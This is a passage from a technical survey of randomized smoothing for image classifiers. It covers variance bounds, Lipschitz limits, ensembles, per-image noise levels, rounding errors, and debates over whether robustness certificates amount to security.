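S is the variance measured on the n copies, and α is the permitted risk. With 10,000 copies, a risk of 0.1% and S = 0.01, the allowance is 0.0057, compared with 0.0195 from Hoeffding's inequality. For an average score of 0.9, the smaller allowance raises the certified radius from 0.59 to 0.62.

The second term in the Bernstein inequality remains even when the variance is zero. With 10,000 copies it is 0.0018, whereas the exact interval for a unanimous vote subtracts only 0.0007. The inequality therefore helps when scores between 0 and 1 vary little, but it doesn't raise the limits in the table above.

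Another loss comes from giving the runner-up all the remaining probability. If A has 45% of the votes and no other class has more than 10%, that shortcut gives no certificate, while using the runner-up's actual share gives a radius of 0.29. Delattre and colleagues report that this loss grows with the noise. The trend is plausible, but some of their printed figures can't be right. They list a radius of 5.89 at σ = 0.25 with 10,000 copies, when the largest possible radius is about 0.8.

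Their full procedure uses a small first sample to find the probability map and temperature that give the largest radius for each image, then certifies that choice on fresh noisy copies. They applied it, without retraining, to a strong existing classifier that removes the noise with a diffusion model before classifying. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose from 58.25% to 60.22% at a radius of 0.5, and from 29.91% to 32.35% at a radius of 1.0. On ImageNet, it rose from 51.55% to 53.85% at a radius of 1.0 and didn't change at 1.5. Computation increased negligibly on CIFAR-10 and by about 9% on ImageNet.

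Users may not be able to rely on all of these gains. The procedure picks a map for each image, so, like HyCAS in the previous section, it may switch to a different classifier after an attack, and the proof doesn't cover that switch. Using one fixed map for all images would solve this problem, but the gains would probably be smaller.

### Combining smoothing with a Lipschitz limit

Delattre and colleagues also show that noise and a Lipschitz limit on the network are more effective together than separately. Noise with σ = 0.5 limits the slope of an averaged score to 0.80, even if the base classifier's score jumps from 0 to 1. Now suppose the base classifier's own slope is also limited to 0.8:

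1. The score can't jump, so the worst case is a straight ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1.25.
2. At the middle of the ramp, the slope of the averaged score is 0.8 times the probability that a noisy copy lands on the ramp.
3. The ramp extends 1.25 standard deviations each way, so that probability is 79%.
4. The averaged score therefore has a slope of at most 0.63.

For a margin of 0.8, this raises the certified radius from 0.50 to 0.63. This improvement of about 26% is the largest the combination can give, and it occurs when the two separate limits are equal.

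They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 5, using 10,000 copies:

| Certificate | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, no noise | 40.0% | 27.2% | 9.2% | 0.004 |
| Noise alone | 47.9% | 28.2% | 0% | 0.9 |
| Both | 52.6% | 39.1% | 13.5% | 0.9 |

The combined certificate is clearly the best of the three, but it takes over 200 times as long to compute as the one without noise. Its certified accuracy is also far below the 60% that the diffusion-based classifier reached at a radius of 0.5, so the choice of network matters much more than this refinement.

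### Ensembles for variance reduction

In 2022, Horváth and colleagues proposed reducing the variance by smoothing an ensemble instead of a single network. According to Delattre and colleagues, the method also adapts the number of copies to each image by checking whether a target radius has been reached.

Suppose the true class's lead over a single rival is normally distributed across noisy copies of an input, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. A single network then classifies 84% of the copies correctly, which gives a certified radius of 0.50 at σ = 0.5. If five such networks average their scores and their leads have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the average lead falls to 0.77. The ensemble classifies 90% of the copies correctly, and the radius rises to 0.65.

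Using an ensemble of five networks raises the true radius as well as improving the estimate, whereas drawing more copies only improves the estimate. But each copy then takes five runs, so a budget of 10,000 runs allows only 2,000 copies. In this example, the ensemble still certifies a larger radius, nearly 0.6 compared with 0.48. If the networks made identical errors, the extra computation would bring no benefit.

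### Why one noise level doesn't suit every image

The noise level that gives the largest certified radius can differ between images. Suppose the base classifier correctly classifies 99.99% of one image's noisy copies at σ = 0.25 and 97% at σ = 1. The image's radius is then 0.93 at σ = 0.25 and 1.88 at σ = 1. For another image, the share falls from 95% to 45%. Its radius is 0.41 at σ = 0.25, but it may get no certificate at σ = 1.

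One solution is to choose the noise level for each image, but an attacker may then be able to change that choice. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the certificate remains valid if the noise level is constant around the image. If the level is constant within a radius R₁, and the classifier with that noise level has a certified radius of R₂, the prediction can't change within the smaller of the two radii.

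Earlier methods met this condition less conveniently. Some stored a region around each image they had already seen and used one noise level inside it, so an answer could depend on previous queries. Sun and colleagues instead treat the choice as a classification problem and smooth it too:

1. A first network looks at many noisy copies of the image and votes for one of three noise levels: 0.25, 0.5 or 1.
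2. The usual smoothing certificate for this vote gives R₁.
3. A second network classifies the image with the chosen noise level, which gives R₂.

If R₁ is 0.7 and R₂ is 0.9, the certified radius is 0.7. Training the first network requires finding the noise level that gives each training image the largest radius. Each stage gets half the permitted risk, which lowers the limit on the radius only slightly, from 1.60 to 1.59 for a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies at σ = 0.5.

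They compare this with single noise levels and with Multiscale, an earlier method that uses the largest noise level able to certify an image. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 copies:

| Noise | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% |
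| σ = 1 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 7.3% |
| Multiscale | 76.5% | 39.2% | 28.5% | 16.0% | 7.9% |
| Dual smoothing | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 8.8% |

Dual smoothing did better than Multiscale at every radius shown except 0. But a single noise level of 0.5 did better than dual smoothing at every radius up to 1.25, even though only dual smoothing's classifier had extra training. The single level's certified accuracy drops to zero at 1.75 because 10,000 noisy copies can't certify a radius above 1.60. With 100,000 copies the limit would be 1.91, so part of dual smoothing's advantage at large radii comes from the sample size.

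ImageNet results were similar. A single noise level of 0.5 gave higher certified accuracy than dual smoothing up to a radius of 1.5, but its accuracy fell to zero at 2.0. At that radius, dual smoothing reached 17.0%, below both Multiscale (25.2%) and a single noise level of 1 (24.0%).

Dual smoothing took 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 14.1 for standard smoothing and an average of 20.2 for Multiscale. It best suits someone who needs some protection at both small and large radii. If only one radius matters, a single noise level chosen for that radius is the better option.

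### High-dimensional images and ℓ∞ attacks

As images get larger, a given ℓ2 radius covers smaller changes per pixel when an attack alters every pixel. Shifting each of an image's d numbers by the same amount produces a change with an ℓ2 norm √d times that amount, so a smoothing radius of R guarantees protection only against shifts of up to R/√d.

*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) gives d as 150,528 for ImageNet, so √d is 388. An ℓ2 radius of 0.64 therefore covers a change of 0.0016 in every number, less than half a brightness level in an ordinary image file. Covering the standard limit of 8/255 would take an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies of an image were classified the same way, reaching that radius would require noise with a standard deviation of 3.2, on images whose values run from 0 to 1.

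Changing the shape of the noise doesn't easily solve this. Hong and colleagues list one distribution whose ℓ∞ radius formula doesn't contain d, but the typical size of that noise grows in proportion to d. At a noise level of 0.5 per pixel, its radius on ImageNet is far smaller than with Gaussian noise.

One proposal uses different amounts of noise for different pixels, so that important pixels can have less. The certified region then allows larger changes to the noisier pixels. But an attacker can choose which pixels to change, so the guaranteed ℓ2 radius depends on the pixel with the least noise. If noise is 0.25 on some pixels and 1 on the rest, the radius is calculated using 0.25. Lower noise on important pixels can still help by raising the vote share.

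### Unequal accuracy and rounding errors

Average certified accuracy can hide large differences between classes. Suppose one class occupies a band of width 0.5 between two others. For an input at the centre of the band, noise with σ = 0.25 leaves 68% of the noisy copies inside the band. With σ = 1, only 20% stay inside and 40% land in each neighbouring class, so the smoothed classifier never predicts the middle class.

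*Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains networks to reduce this inequality. The method penalises the largest eigenvalue of the confusion matrix, a table of how often each class is mistaken for each other class. Suppose a network mistakes 40% of cats for dogs and 30% of dogs for cats, and misclassifies 2% of ships. The average error is 24%, but the largest eigenvalue is 0.35, much closer to the 40% error on cats. Penalising it therefore pushes training to reduce errors on the worst classes.

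They derive the penalty from a PAC-Bayes bound on the worst class's error. The bound also contains the product of the layers' norms, which can be very large in a deep network, so it is more useful for explaining the method than for predicting an error rate. They report significantly better worst-class certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on a reduced version of ImageNet.

Rounding is a smaller but more basic problem. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. For example, 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1,000 are about 0.00006 apart, so a margin between two such scores can be wrong by about that much. An attacker could look for an input just inside the reported radius where the prediction changes. One remedy is to calculate an upper bound on the rounding error and subtract it before reporting the radius.

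Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call for code for certificates to get the same care as code for differential privacy, a method for protecting personal data with noise. People who implemented differential privacy had to deal with rounding problems and attacks that exploited them.

### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Rounding is a minor part of Cullen and colleagues' case. They mainly argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security, because users may expect more from a certificate than it provides. A certificate doesn't show whether the prediction is correct or whether someone has already altered the input. They give the example of a classifier that returns the same class for every input with a probability of 75%, so that all its predictions are certified, including the wrong ones.

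If an attacker moves an image far into the wrong class, the attacked image can also have a certificate, but that certificate covers the wrong prediction staying the same under further small changes.

This objection is weaker when the attacker's limit is known. Suppose no attacker can change an image by more than 0.5, and the image that arrives has a certified radius of 0.6. The original image lies within 0.5 of it and must get the same prediction, so no attack changed the prediction. If the prediction is wrong, it would also have been wrong without an attack. Cullen and colleagues accept this reasoning. But nobody can make a real attacker respect a limit, and a rotated image can look normal even though its ℓ2 distance from the original is large.

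They also warn that certificates can help attackers. An attacker can use a published radius to rule out the region where no adversarial example exists and search elsewhere. They recommend showing certificates only to people who already have trusted access to the model.

One reply is that partial protection is better than none. Cullen and colleagues agree that it can improve security, but they expect the word "guarantee" to make users neglect other precautions. They support this prediction mainly by comparison with differential privacy rather than with evidence about users of certificates. Another reply is that current research is for specialists, who know the limits. Cullen and colleagues answer that specialists pass these results on to people who don't know those limits.

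### Paying less for a weaker guarantee

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, point out that most inputs to a real system are not attacks, so running the network thousands of times to certify each one is largely wasted computation. They replace most certificates with a check that runs the network once on a noisy copy of the input and approves the prediction if the network's confidence is above a threshold.

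The guarantee is marginal, which means that it holds on average over inputs and not for each one. With the usual setting, on average at most 5% of future inputs get approval although an attack changed their prediction. To set the threshold, they run the full smoothing certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images and count those that the check approves but the certificate rejects. If k of n images fall into this group, the threshold must be high enough that:

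(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ)

The right-hand side is below 5% because an attack of size r can make approval more likely, and the smoothing proof limits by how much. These are their results on ImageNet with σ = 0.5, with the right-hand side of the formula in the last column:

| Radius r | Approved by smoothing | Approved by the cheap check | Limit on calibration images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 2.7% |
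| 0.25 | 64.9% | 46.3% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 54.7% | 29.0% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 45.5% | None | 0.08% |

The result is missing because no threshold can bring the left-hand side of the formula down to 0.08%. The experiments used at most 500 calibration images, so that side is at least 0.2% even when k is zero. A variant that draws up to 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image does work at 0.75.

Smoothing took 2,000 runs per image. The single-check method took 51, one for the check and 50 for the vote among copies that produced the prediction. A hybrid version, which runs the full certificate whenever the check rejects an image, averaged 829 runs at a radius of 0.14. It approved 72.4% of images, more than smoothing did. The additional 2.3% are images that smoothing did not certify. They passed because the guarantee is weaker, so they don't show an improvement.

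Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that the error rate can exceed 5% for particular classes, or when new images differ from the calibration images. The guarantee assumes that the unaltered images come from the usual source, but an attacker who can choose which image to submit can look for those on which the check fails. The researchers therefore suggest uses where some errors are acceptable, such as checking large data sets, monitoring a system or deciding which inputs need the full certificate.
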